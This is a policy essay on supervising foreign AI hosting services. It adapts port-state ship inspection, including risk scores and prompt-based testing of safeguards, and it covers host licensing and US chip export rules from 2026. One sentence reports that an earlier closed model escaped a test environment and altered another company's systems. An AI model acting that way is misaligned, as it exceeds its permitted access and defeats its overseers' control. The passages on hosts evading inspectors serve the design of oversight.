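The EU's new ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent can also cover hosts, so it could lead to a case against a host abroad. If that host ignored the regulator, as Clearview did, the regulator would have to turn to companies within its reach, such as app stores, card networks or the host's data centre.

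## Inspection by the country where the service is used

If a flag state supervises its ships badly, the country whose port a ship enters can inspect the ship and detain it until the owner repairs it. Port authorities routinely use this power, called port state control, on foreign companies that a regulator would struggle to fine. It works even if the owner has few other assets, because a detained ship earns nothing. A country could similarly test the foreign AI hosts that serve its residents and shut out those that fail, but it would have no asset comparable to a ship that it could detain.

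### How ports inspect foreign ships

Countries have had rules for inspecting foreign ships since 1929, but made little regular use of them until a series of serious accidents, including the wreck of the tanker Amoco Cadiz in 1978. In 1982 fourteen European countries agreed to coordinate their inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. It now has 27 members, according to a press release from Paris MoU (2026), which runs the system. The memorandum is a voluntary agreement between maritime authorities, but the EU has made its provisions binding on EU members. Eight other regions have similar agreements. Authorities in the Asia-Pacific agreement carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025, the most in its history, according to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

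Inspectors check ships against international conventions on safety, pollution and crew conditions. They apply the same standards to every foreign ship, even if its flag state hasn't joined the relevant convention. Without this principle, known as "no more favourable treatment", an owner could avoid a convention by registering the ship in a country that hasn't joined it.

Graziano, Cariou and colleagues (2017), in *Port state control inspections in the European Union*, describe how the Paris system works:

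1. A shared database gives each ship a risk profile. The profile depends on the ship's type, whether it is more than 12 years old, and the records of its flag, classification society and operating company. It also takes account of the ship's own defects and detentions over the past 36 months.
2. The profile determines how often ports inspect the ship. They must inspect a high-risk ship once six months have passed since its last inspection, a standard-risk ship after 12 months and a low-risk ship after 36.
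3. An inspector goes on board and checks the certificates and the general condition of the ship. If there are clear grounds for suspicion, a more detailed inspection follows. Some ships get an expanded inspection covering 14 risk areas.
4. The port can require the owner to correct defects, and detain the ship until this happens.
5. Paris MoU publishes the results for each ship. Its members can ban a ship from all their ports if they have detained it repeatedly, or if it sails without going to the agreed repair yard.

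*Port State Control* (2026), the Paris MoU's annual report, records 16,474 ship inspections in 2025. Inspectors found defects during 9,879 of them and detained ships 688 times. The detentions amount to 4.18% of inspections, up from 2.94% in 2020. No single kind of defect explains the increase.

Between 2023 and 2025 there were only 45 bans, compared with about 2,000 detentions. Of those bans, 33 were for repeated detentions, 11 for not going to the repair yard and one for leaving port while under detention.

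The Paris MoU also sorts flags into white, grey and black lists, using three years of inspection results. It compares each flag's detentions with a 7% detention rate, allowing for chance. For a flag with N inspections, the limits are 0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)). Flags with more detentions than the upper limit go on the black list, those with fewer than the lower limit go on the white list, and the rest are grey. The Comoros had 59 detentions in 254 inspections, above its upper limit of 25, which put it on the black list. Panama had 338 detentions in 5,731 inspections, below its lower limit of 369, which put it on the white list, although Lloyd's List had earlier reported it as grey. There are now 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black.

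### Whether inspections make ships safer

Ships usually have fewer defects at their next inspection. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) uses 4,080 Swedish observations from 1996 to 2001. In 874 repeat inspections, inspectors reported 63% fewer defects than at the previous inspection.

That fall may exaggerate the effect. If an unusually strict inspector lists eight defects and an average one comes next, the number will probably drop even if the owner has repaired nothing. Comparing inspected ships with similar uninspected ones would be more convincing, but nobody knows how many defects the uninspected ships have.

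Some defects also recur. Mejia, Cariou and Wolff (2010), in *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*, studied 42,071 inspections by countries around the Indian Ocean. A ship with a fire-safety defect at one inspection was about 17 percentage points more likely to have one at the next, compared with an overall probability of 36%. For defective certificates, the increase was only 6 points. Owners probably find it easier to correct paperwork than to replace equipment, and AI hosts might likewise publish a good policy long before they have a filter that works well.

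Accident records are closer to what the public cares about. Knapp (2007), in *The Econometrics of Maritime Safety*, combined data on 183,000 inspections and 11,000 accidents. Inspections had a measurable effect on the probability of very serious accidents, but not of less serious ones. These effects are hard to estimate because ports deliberately choose risky ships to inspect, so inspected ships could have more accidents than others even if every inspection helped.

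*Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections* (Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij, 2011) estimates how much money inspections save, using data on more than half a million ship arrivals and the insured values of ships, cargo and liabilities. The average saving per inspection was between 70,000 and 190,000 dollars, but the median was only 20,000 to 45,000. Most of the benefit therefore comes from a minority of inspections, and savings were higher for older and larger ships.

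This is a good reason to concentrate on risky ships, though predictions of risk are imperfect. In *Improved strategies for the maritime industry to target vessels for inspection*, Knapp and Heij (2019) found that better targeting could reduce the number of risky ships that inspectors missed by 14% to 27% compared with choosing ships at random, which would still leave most of the misses. Mejia and colleagues also point out that ports look for ships they are likely to detain, which may not be the ships most likely to have an accident.

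Together, the studies make it fairly likely that port inspections prevent some serious accidents. None is a randomised experiment, and the 63% figure shouldn't be read as a reduction in accidents.

### Uneven inspectors and ships that avoid them

European ship inspectors get different results even though they work under the same binding rules. Graziano and colleagues analysed 32,206 inspections from 2014 and 2015 in 25 countries. Ports had detained 0.9% of the youngest ships and 8.5% of those over 30 years old, so the analysis allowed for differences in the ships each country received, but it still found significant differences between countries. The size of the inspection team was related to the number of defects and detentions, and an inspector's professional background was related to the kind of defects found, though less consistently.

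Mejia and colleagues found a similar difference around the Indian Ocean. After adjusting for the ship's type and age, they found that a defect recorded in Australia was 9.4 percentage points more likely to concern fire safety than one recorded in the region's smaller inspecting countries. Knapp found that differences in detention between regional agreements were mostly due to the inspecting countries and how they treated defects, not the ships.

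The United States inspects ships under its own programme, which had an annual detention rate of 0.85% in 2025, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026). That is about a fifth of the Paris rate, but the comparison can't show which inspectors are stricter, because the United States may receive better ships or count detentions differently.

Uneven inspection gives shipowners a reason to choose lenient ports, which Graziano and colleagues call "port-shopping". It is hard to establish how often they do this, because a ship may also change its route for commercial reasons. Owners can also change a ship's flag or classification society to make its record look better. Knapp suggests treating a change of ownership or classification society as a reason to inspect a ship.

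The Paris MoU says that substandard ships increasingly pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port, which puts them outside its regular inspections. An open-weight model that someone downloads once and runs at home is similarly outside the reach of regular inspection.

### A shared register and risk score for hosts

A hosted model is easier to inspect than a downloaded one because a host that wants to sell in country E has to answer requests from there, and an inspector in E can send them too. One laboratory could test hosts anywhere in the world without sending staff to 27 countries, which would avoid some of the unevenness in inspection between ports.

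The regulators would first need a shared register of hosts. Each entry could list the host's legal name, its owners, its data-centre provider and the models it sells. A digital fingerprint would identify the exact weights, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so regulators would also have to track the owners and machines. Otherwise the owners of the company in B could close it after a failed test and return under another name.

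The Paris risk profile could be adapted roughly as follows:

| What counts for a ship | What could count for a host |
|---|---|
| Type of ship | Abilities of its strongest model, and whether it sells altered versions |
| Age | How far its software is behind on security updates |
| Record of the flag | Test results of other hosts registered in the same country |
| Record of the classification society | Record of the auditor that certified the host |
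| Record of the operating company | Record of other hosts with the same owners |
| Defects and detentions in the past 36 months | Failed tests and confirmed misuse in the past 36 months |

A new host should start in the high-risk group, so that an owner who has just closed a failed host gains no advantage by opening another. A reputable start-up could leave the group after several good results.

Auditors need public track records because a certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. In 2025 the Paris MoU linked ship detentions to the work of DNV, a large classification society, in 8 of 6,078 inspections. For the small organisations it groups as "other", the figure was 11 of 95. If regulators published similar results for AI auditors, hosts would have less reason to choose the most lenient one.

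The biggest gap is the lack of an agreed standard. The fourteen countries that began the Paris system of port inspection started with a voluntary agreement, but they had existing conventions to enforce. No convention covers which requests an AI host must refuse or how it must check its customers. A group of countries could start with a voluntary agreement to make hosts refuse a short list of requests, such as those for help with breaking into computers or making biological weapons, and add to the list later.

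### How many test prompts are enough

Suppose the laboratory opens an ordinary account with the host in B and sends prompts that the host should refuse. Each time the host gives real help, the safeguard has failed. If it fails on a share p of prompts, the chance that n independent prompts reveal at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 2% and 150 prompts, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%.

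Rarer failures require many more prompts:

| Share of prompts on which the safeguard fails | Chance that 150 prompts find a failure | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | More than 99.9% | 59 |
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
| 1% | 78% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 53% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 2,995 |

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If the laboratory wrote only 15 different requests and reworded each one ten times, and the host treated all ten versions alike, the chance of finding a failure would fall from 95% to 26%, the same as with 15 prompts.

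Passing the test wouldn't mean a host is secure either. A host with a 2% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing, and a criminal who tried 50 different approaches against it would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Criminals also look for prompts that work instead of choosing them at random. The test is much better at catching hosts with no safeguards than at certifying hosts with good ones. If the company in B had removed its model's refusals and added no filter, inspectors would probably need only a handful of prompts to detect it.

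A rule that punished every failure would penalize good hosts too. If all 67 companies in OpenRouter's directory had a failure rate of only 0.1%, about nine would fail at least once in a 150-prompt test. The Paris method of allowing for chance would be fairer. With 1,000 prompts and a benchmark failure rate of 2%, a host would go on the black list if it failed more than 28 times and on the white list if it failed fewer than 12 times. Hosts in between would be tested again.

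The choice of prompts matters as much as their number. The laboratory would have to keep them secret and replace them regularly, because a host could otherwise block only those prompts. It would also need to include harmless requests that look suspicious, such as a student's question about how an old virus worked, because a host that refused everything would pass a test made up only of dangerous requests, even though its service would be useless.

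### What prompts cannot reveal

A host can pass the test and load different weights the next day. He and colleagues found that the quality of some hosts' answers changed without notice within weeks, so even an honest host might no longer be running what the laboratory tested.

Spreading the same prompts over many days makes the laboratory much more likely to catch a host that sometimes runs an altered model. Suppose a host runs the altered model on one day in ten, and that model answers half of the forbidden prompts, while its usual model answers none. If the laboratory sends all 150 prompts on one random day, it has a 10% chance of catching the host. If it sends five prompts on each of 30 random days, the chance rises to about 95%. Between these tests, the laboratory could use the statistical method that Li and colleagues describe to check whether the host's answers still match those of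 a trusted copy of the model.

Inspection won't catch a host that recognises the inspectors. The host could give them the safe model and sell the altered one to customers who came through a private introduction. Inspectors can make themselves harder to recognise by using new accounts, different payment cards and several routers, but they can't easily pass for a criminal's trusted contact.

An inspector who only sends prompts also can't see whether the host keeps records, whether anyone reads them, or whether it would tell the authorities about an attack. A host that refuses dangerous requests may still let the same customer try thousands of times.

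Drills could reveal some of this. The laboratory could send a series of suspicious requests from one account and see whether the host closes the account. It could report a staged incident and time the host's response, or ask a week later for the records of its own account. A host that keeps no prompts would fail the last drill even if it does this to protect privacy, so regulators would have to decide beforehand which records they want hosts to keep.

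Regulators wouldn't have to run every drill every month. The Paris MoU runs campaigns in which inspectors focus on one subject. In autumn 2024 they looked at crew wages and employment contracts on 3,863 ships and detained 30 over problems they found. A yearly campaign on incident handling could work the same way. Answering some questions would still require access to the host's staff and machines, which a foreign regulator can request but usually can't compel.

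### Shutting a failed host out of the market

If the host in country B fails the inspection and doesn't correct the problem, country E has to order companies under its jurisdiction to stop dealing with the host, because there is nothing E can detain.

- **Routers** can remove it from their lists, which cuts off every customer who reaches it that way. This matters little to a host that sells mostly through its own website.
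- **App stores** can remove its app. As with DeepSeek in Italy, people may still be able to use the model elsewhere.
- **Payment companies** can close its account. The spam-advertised shops found this difficult to get around, but a host that takes cryptocurrency would be less affected.
- **Public buyers** can refuse to sign contracts with hosts that aren't on the white list. A government can usually do this through its purchasing rules.
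- **Business customers** can be required to use only hosts that have passed. The travel agency has a known address and something to lose, so E can enforce this rule against it.

These measures could give a poor host a much stronger reason to take care than liability does, because a careless host could lose business before anyone is hurt. For the host with 500,000 euros in assets, care would cost 60,000 euros a year but save only 7,500 euros a year in liability. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance each year of catching a careless host, which then loses a year's profit from customers in E. Care is then worth its cost if that profit is more than about 55,000 euros. If the host fears only the loss of business after a real disaster, the profit has to be more than about 4 million euros.

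Like sanctions on bulletproof hosts, the threat has little effect on a host whose customers are mostly criminals, unless the model it runs is so large that the host needs honest customers' money to pay for the machines.

Market access would therefore work best on hosts that are careless but want ordinary business. It would also make the remaining hosts easier to spot, since investigators would have fewer places to look.

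### Certifying countries instead of hosts

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed certifying whole jurisdictions. A new international organisation would check whether a country's oversight of AI meets agreed standards. Countries would enforce the standards by banning imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions.

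This would save E from judging every host. B would have a reason to supervise the company itself, because one careless host could endanger the certificate that all of B's other hosts depended on. The arrangement could also help with what prompts can't reveal, because B's officials can demand records and enter a building.

The main difficulty is that good laws don't guarantee good supervision, as the shell-company experiment showed. An organisation that certified countries based on their laws alone would probably overrate some of them. It could do better by using host tests as evidence, much as the Paris MoU bases its flag lists on ship inspections.

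Certification also applies to a whole country, so if B lost its certificate, careful hosts there would lose their customers along with the careless one. Withholding a certificate from the United States would affect most of the independent hosting on OpenRouter, so other countries might hesitate to do it however weak American supervision was.

The import ban would apply to a company in E that builds B's service into its product, but not to a person in E who downloads the weights from B and runs them privately, because no product or paid service crosses the border after the download. The person can also download the weights from a server in a certified country instead.

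### Making safety review a condition of sale

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, focuses on the model rather than the country or the host. He wants the United States to require a safety review of every advanced model sold there, open or closed, foreign or domestic, and to ban those that fail. He opposes a general ban on open-weight models, but argues that publishing the weights doesn't remove the risks that justify a review. Meta, for example, planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, although an earlier closed version had escaped a test environment and altered another company's systems.

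Critics reply that a review is pointless if anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, through further training or by training another model on their output. That is true, but only the developer of a closed model can watch for such attempts and stop them. A review of an open-weight model would therefore have to cover what the model could do after someone had removed its refusals.

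MacCarthy also argues that a ban could be enforced. Most people get weights from a repository such as Hugging Face or run them on the servers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A ban would push dangerous models into an underground market like the one for stolen credit cards, which ordinary companies avoid. He compares a ban to gun control, which some people evade but which he thinks still protects the public.

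The comparison is only partly convincing. A gun dealer has to obtain each weapon, while a single surviving copy of the weights can supply any number of hosts. But the largest models need expensive machines, so a ban on hosting them would be harder to evade than a ban on hosting small ones. It would probably reduce casual and commercial use a good deal, but do much less to stop a determined group that already had the weights.

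MacCarthy accepts that hosts and customers outside American jurisdiction are the real enforcement problem. He proposes cooperation, particularly with China, and regards access to the American market as leverage. He argues that the United States gives up this leverage by exempting open-weight models from its review. Chinese developers that sell their own hosted services have a commercial reason to comply. The company in B has less reason to, because it can take the weights without joining any negotiations and sell to customers elsewhere.

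A review of the developer's model could reveal a dangerous ability before release, when the developer can still remove it, while a test of B's service could reveal that B had removed a safeguard or never added a filter. E would need both to cover the altered model in the example.

### Objections to shutting out foreign hosts

A country that blocks a foreign service may be breaking its World Trade Organization commitments, as Antigua argued when the United States restricted online gambling. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the restrictions were necessary to protect public morals. But the United States lost because it hadn't shown that it treated foreign and domestic companies alike when they took remote bets on horse races. Country E would therefore have a stronger defense if its own hosts had to pass the same test. A rule based on a host's country would be harder to defend than one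 based on the host's test results, unless B had a fair chance to earn a certificate.

People use language models to read, write and argue, so blocking a host also blocks a large amount of lawful expression. A government that began by testing whether models help with break-ins could later add questions about its own politicians. This risk is greater than with ship inspections, because ships' safety equipment isn't used to express opinions. A published list of prohibited categories, a right of appeal to a court and a ban on testing political views would reduce the risk. The test prompts would have to stay secret, so an independent body would need to check that they matched the list. Governments could still abuse the system, and people who downloaded a model before the block would be the least affected.

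Running a few hundred prompts costs little, but someone has to judge the answers. If the laboratory tested five models at each of the 67 companies in OpenRouter's directory every month, with 150 prompts per model, it would receive about 50,000 answers a month. Reading them at two minutes each would take roughly 1,700 hours, the work of about ten full-time people, or more than a quarter of the AI Office's evaluation unit. Software could do most of the reading, and the risk score would reduce the number of tests, so the cost to regulators looks manageable. Small hosts may find it harder to pay for filters and drills, and some careful ones could leave the market.

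**Sovereignty.** Port inspectors act inside their own country, and so does a laboratory that sends prompts from E as a customer would. E can also decide which services its own companies may buy. But if E demands the host's records, B's law may forbid the host from handing them over. Countries without a laboratory would depend on lists drawn up by others, and a single large market could set the rules for everyone. The Paris MoU reduces this problem by enforcing conventions that flag states helped to negotiate. B would have a better reason to accept E's verdict if it had a say in the standard and could see the evidence against its host.

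## Licensing of hosts and control through chip supply

An inspector can shut out a host only after it has started selling. A licensing authority could decide beforehand who may sell access to AI models, and later withdraw permission from companies that broke its conditions. But licensing does little if unlicensed hosts can keep operating. One way to stop them is to restrict their access to chips. In November 2026 the United States began using its control over chips to limit who may rent them in other countries.

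### What a host licence could require

A host licence is official permission to run AI models for customers. The table lists six conditions an authority could attach to it.

| Condition | What the host would have to do | Who would benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified customers | Establish who each customer is and who owns it | Police tracing an attacker | False papers and shell companies |
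| Logging | Keep requests and answers for a fixed period | Police and victims who need evidence | Honest customers lose privacy |
| Incident reports | Tell the authority about serious misuse within days | Other hosts and possible victims | A host may not notice misuse, or may keep quiet |
| Approved models | Run only weights on an official list | Everyone at risk from altered models | The list needs constant updating and limits lawful use |
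| Insurance | Buy cover that victims can claim from directly | Victims | Insurers have few past claims from which to set a price |
| Local representative | Appoint someone in country E to receive orders and lawsuits | Regulators and victims | The representative may own nothing |

The conditions depend on one another. A host that keeps no records will have little to put in an incident report, and records are of limited use if the customer gave a false name.

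In the running example, a licensed host that took care and insured itself fully would be 100,000 euros a year worse off than a careless competitor with few assets, unless the authority could keep unlicensed hosts out.

China already has something close to a licence for AI services. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, explain that every service open to the public must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before it starts. More than 700 models had filed by the end of 2025. Products must display their filing numbers, and the regulator can fine or suspend a provider. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. But the Chinese system also censors political content, and it covers services for the public in China, so it offers little protection to people in E.

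Country B could license its own hosts, but it would pay for the supervision while most of the benefit went to foreigners. Country E could require a licence from every host that sells to its residents, but it would need routers, app stores and payment companies to enforce the requirement. A country that controls something hosts need, such as chips, could make the data-centre owner in C enforce the rules.

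### Know-your-customer rules for computing

Proposals to regulate AI through the companies that rent out computers first focused on training models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) traces the idea to Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who argued that the United States should make cloud companies identify customers that use their machines for advanced AI development. They borrowed this requirement from banking, where such checks help authorities find money launderers.

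*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) describes four possible roles for cloud companies: securing computers and models, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by cutting customers off. All four could apply to the data-centre owner in C.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that never took effect. It would have required American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identity of foreign customers. The cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

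Even if the rule had been in force, it would have done little about the company in B. Removing a model's safeguards takes too little computing to have counted as training a large model. If the owner in C was a foreign company renting out its own machines, it would have had no duty to check anyone. If the owner was an American company, it would have had to collect a name, but that could have been the name of a shell company bought by email, as the experiment with invented customers showed.

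Checking a host's customers is harder than checking a data centre's tenants. Ansari points out that a company training a model is usually a large, identifiable customer with a long-running job, while a host receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them written by software. An attacker can also spread requests over many accounts so that no single account looks suspicious. Because a host could have a million customers, compared with perhaps fifty tenants for a data-centre owner, it would probably have to limit full identity checks to heavy users and those who want the most dangerous abilities.

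### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

For years, American export law left remote access to computing power largely unregulated. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, decided that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert that the law firm Wiley published in November 2026. The bureau confirmed this in 2014. It also held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server was not an export, as long as the foreigner could not download it.

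The order of June 12, 2026 departed from that position by treating access to a hosted model as an export, even though the weights never left Anthropic's control. It led Anthropic to switch off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the department cited a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking, and this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. By July 1 the department had reversed the ban on Fable 5, without settling whether remote access to a model is an export.

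The order worked quickly because one company both owned the weights and ran the service. With an open-weight model, the department would have had to send a similar order to every American host, and hosts in other countries could have ignored it. The department would also have faced a legal obstacle, because American export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can obtain freely.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such orders drive customers to Chinese open-weight models. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any company could download and use across borders. The Japanese developer Sakana promoted its own model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser consider these releases a response to the order. The order may explain the advertising and perhaps the timing, but a large model can't be trained overnight.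 Chinese open-weight models had also been gaining users on OpenRouter since late 2024, long before the order. The order probably strengthened this trend, though nobody has measured by how much.

The Trump administration reportedly also considered an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have issued one, and the chip rule it published in November doesn't include such liability. If hosting a Chinese model were enough to make a company liable, a host that screened its customers would be as liable as one that didn't. Hosts would have a reason to drop Chinese models, but no added reason to take more care with American ones.

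### How the November 2026 rule reaches data centres abroad

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. For a large model, the most obvious chokepoint is the supply of advanced chips, most of which come from American companies.

Until a new US rule took effect on November 19, a Chinese company that could not buy the best Nvidia chips could legally rent them in a country such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was already studying these rentals in August, after Kimi K3 had drawn attention to them, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions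 through data centres in third countries. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

The rule can apply in country C because American export law still covers a chip after it leaves the United States. For example, a Malaysian company that buys Nvidia chips may need an American licence to pass them to another Malaysian company. Under the main provision, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant volume" of computing to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. A seller can't avoid the requirement just by not asking, because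 American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge.

A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains how the bureau tried to close the obvious gaps:

- The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a unified whole. An operator can't split one large cluster between two buildings to stay below the limit.
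- A later change of use can require a new licence. If a data centre bought its chips for Malaysian customers and then wants to rent them to a large Chinese one, its owner has to apply, even if it took no part in the original sale.
- Building the chips into a foreign product doesn't free them from the rule. Other export controls often ignore a small share of American parts, but this one has no such allowance.

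Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so they risk losing their supply of new chips. The bureau will consider each application individually, which is more generous than its policy on sales. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), it normally refuses exports of the chips concerned to companies headquartered in these countries, even if the chips would stay outside them.

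Another part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the required reports are filed, which must happen every month according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Commerce Department may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. This gives the government of C a reason to watch its own data centres, much as threats made tax havens sign information treaties.

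The rule also removed a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* had introduced the control in January 2025, but the government never enforced it. Its removal does not affect the company in B, because the control never covered published weights.

### How much hosting fits below the threshold

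A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its rating is roughly 15,800. A data centre could therefore provide a Chinese company with about 760 H100s, or about 380 chips twice as fast, before reaching the threshold.

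The next table gives estimates of what 760 H100s can do. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a server usually holds eight. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per parameter, so one copy needs three servers, which also leaves room for users' text.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at the threshold | 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 | About 760 |
| Memory in three servers | 24 × 80 gigabytes | 1.92 terabytes |
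| Copies of Kimi K3 | 760 ÷ 24 | 31 |
| Share of the threshold used by one copy | 24 ÷ 760 | About 3% |
| Time needed for 10^25 training operations | 10^25 ÷ (760 × 4 × 10^14 per second) | About 381 days |

The last row is based on the assumption that the chips run at 40% of their top speed at the 16-bit precision often used for training. A Chinese company that stayed just below the American limit would need more than a year to train a model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to training the largest models.

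It leaves much more room for hosting, because each copy can serve many customers at once. If one copy processed 10,000 tokens a second, counting both requests and answers, 31 copies could handle about 27 billion tokens a day. That would be less than a thousandth of what Fireworks processes, but enough for about 270,000 people using 100,000 tokens a day each.

The definition of linked data centres also suits training better than serving. Machines that train a model together must constantly exchange data, whereas two copies of a finished model can work in different countries without contact. If one operator divides requests between the copies, their data centres may count as linked. It is less clear whether they do if the customer's own software chooses where to send each request.

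A safety rule covering a single copy of Kimi K3 would need a threshold about thirty times lower, at roughly 380,000. That threshold would also cover universities and ordinary companies with three servers. Smaller models can run on even less hardware, so a threshold low enough to cover every dangerous host would also include a great many harmless chip users.

### A nationality test without safety duties

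The November rule is based on who the customer is, regardless of how carefully the customer runs its models. The next table applies the remote-access provision to four hypothetical hosts that rent H100s in Malaysia. The data-centre owner might separately need a licence to bring the chips into Malaysia.

| Host | Chips rented | Does the remote-access provision require a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer running its own model with good safeguards | 2,000 | Yes |
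| Singaporean subsidiary of that developer | 2,000 | Yes |
| Independent company from B, with no Chinese parent, selling a model without safeguards | 2,000 | No |
| Chinese-owned host selling a model without safeguards | 700 | No |

Some Chinese developers sell access through Singaporean companies, but the rule would still cover them because it is based on a company's ultimate parent. An independent company, however, could download the same developer's weights and run them on the same machines without a licence. The rule could therefore shift the hosting of Chinese models from their developers to other companies, which may know less about the models.

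Data centres must investigate their customers, including anyone who indirectly owns or controls those customers. This know-your-customer duty only requires the data centre's owner in C to find out whether the company in B belongs to somebody in a listed country. The rule doesn't require either company to test a model, refuse dangerous requests, keep logs, report incidents or compensate anyone.

The same system could be used to enforce a safety rule. The United States could require a licence to supply chips to any data centre that rents more than a certain amount of computing to an unlicensed host. The data centre's owner in C would then ask the company in B for its licence before signing a contract. In the example, vetting tenants costs the owner 90,000 euros a year. If losing access to new chips would cost it 2 million euros, vetting would be worthwhile once the yearly chance of being caught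 exceeded 4.5%. The risk of losing chips gives a solvent company in C a reason to act, which damages claims against a poor company in B don't.

Such a rule would still need a legal basis. The bureau justifies the current rule by citing threats to American security, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Help with break-ins could fit this list, but a bad answer that costs a European business 10 million euros hardly could. E's protection would therefore depend on American priorities.

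### The first weeks of the rule

Chip suppliers can put pressure on data centres before a government does. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on November 7 that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. A supplier could in principle demand safety checks in the same way, though it would risk losing sales to competitors that didn't.

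*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes reports that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Banks had reportedly suspended loans for related projects, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. According to *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a news summary of the firm's work, customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled 12.58 billion dollars of cloud business since the rule took effect just over two weeks earlier.

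These reports suggest that the threat of losing chip supply can change data centres' behaviour faster than one might expect, given that they already own enough chips to run for years. Lenders and suppliers think about future growth, and they acted before the 90 days were up. But the total includes delays and, as with bank deposits that left tax havens, doesn't show where the business went. Customers may have stopped using the chips or found them elsewhere.

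Many chips also seem to escape control altogether. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be about a million H100s. Part of its evidence is trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment by value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was first shipped. The category includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues calculate average prices of 350,000 to 450,000 dollars for units from Indonesia and Malaysia, which suggests that they are AI servers. The statistics are consistent with large-scale smuggling, but they don't identify the chips or how they were used. A host that needs only 24 chips would be much harder to detect than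 shipments of this size.

### Other chips and smaller hosts

Hosts could also escape these controls by using chips that the United States doesn't control. Graylin and Rosenwasser see the chip controls as a warning, because Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones during three years of restrictions. They also say that after Washington allowed limited exports of Nvidia's H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying it, even though it was better than the Chinese alternatives. The Chinese government apparently accepted worse chips in the short term to build up its own industry.

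Slower chips handicap hosting less than training. A host can use more of them or accept slower answers, and it doesn't need tens of thousands of chips working together. Chinese manufacturers could eventually supply data centres in third countries, though China's draft export catalogue would restrict some AI chip designs. A rule enforced through the supply of American chips is therefore likely to become unenforceable for hosts sooner than for the largest training runs.

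SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move training to China and run their finished models abroad. The computers that serve customers would then remain in countries where American export law has some influence. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. This is a loophole in a rule meant to slow Chinese AI, but it would help a rule meant to make hosts behave safely, because American courts and regulators would have direct jurisdiction over the machines.

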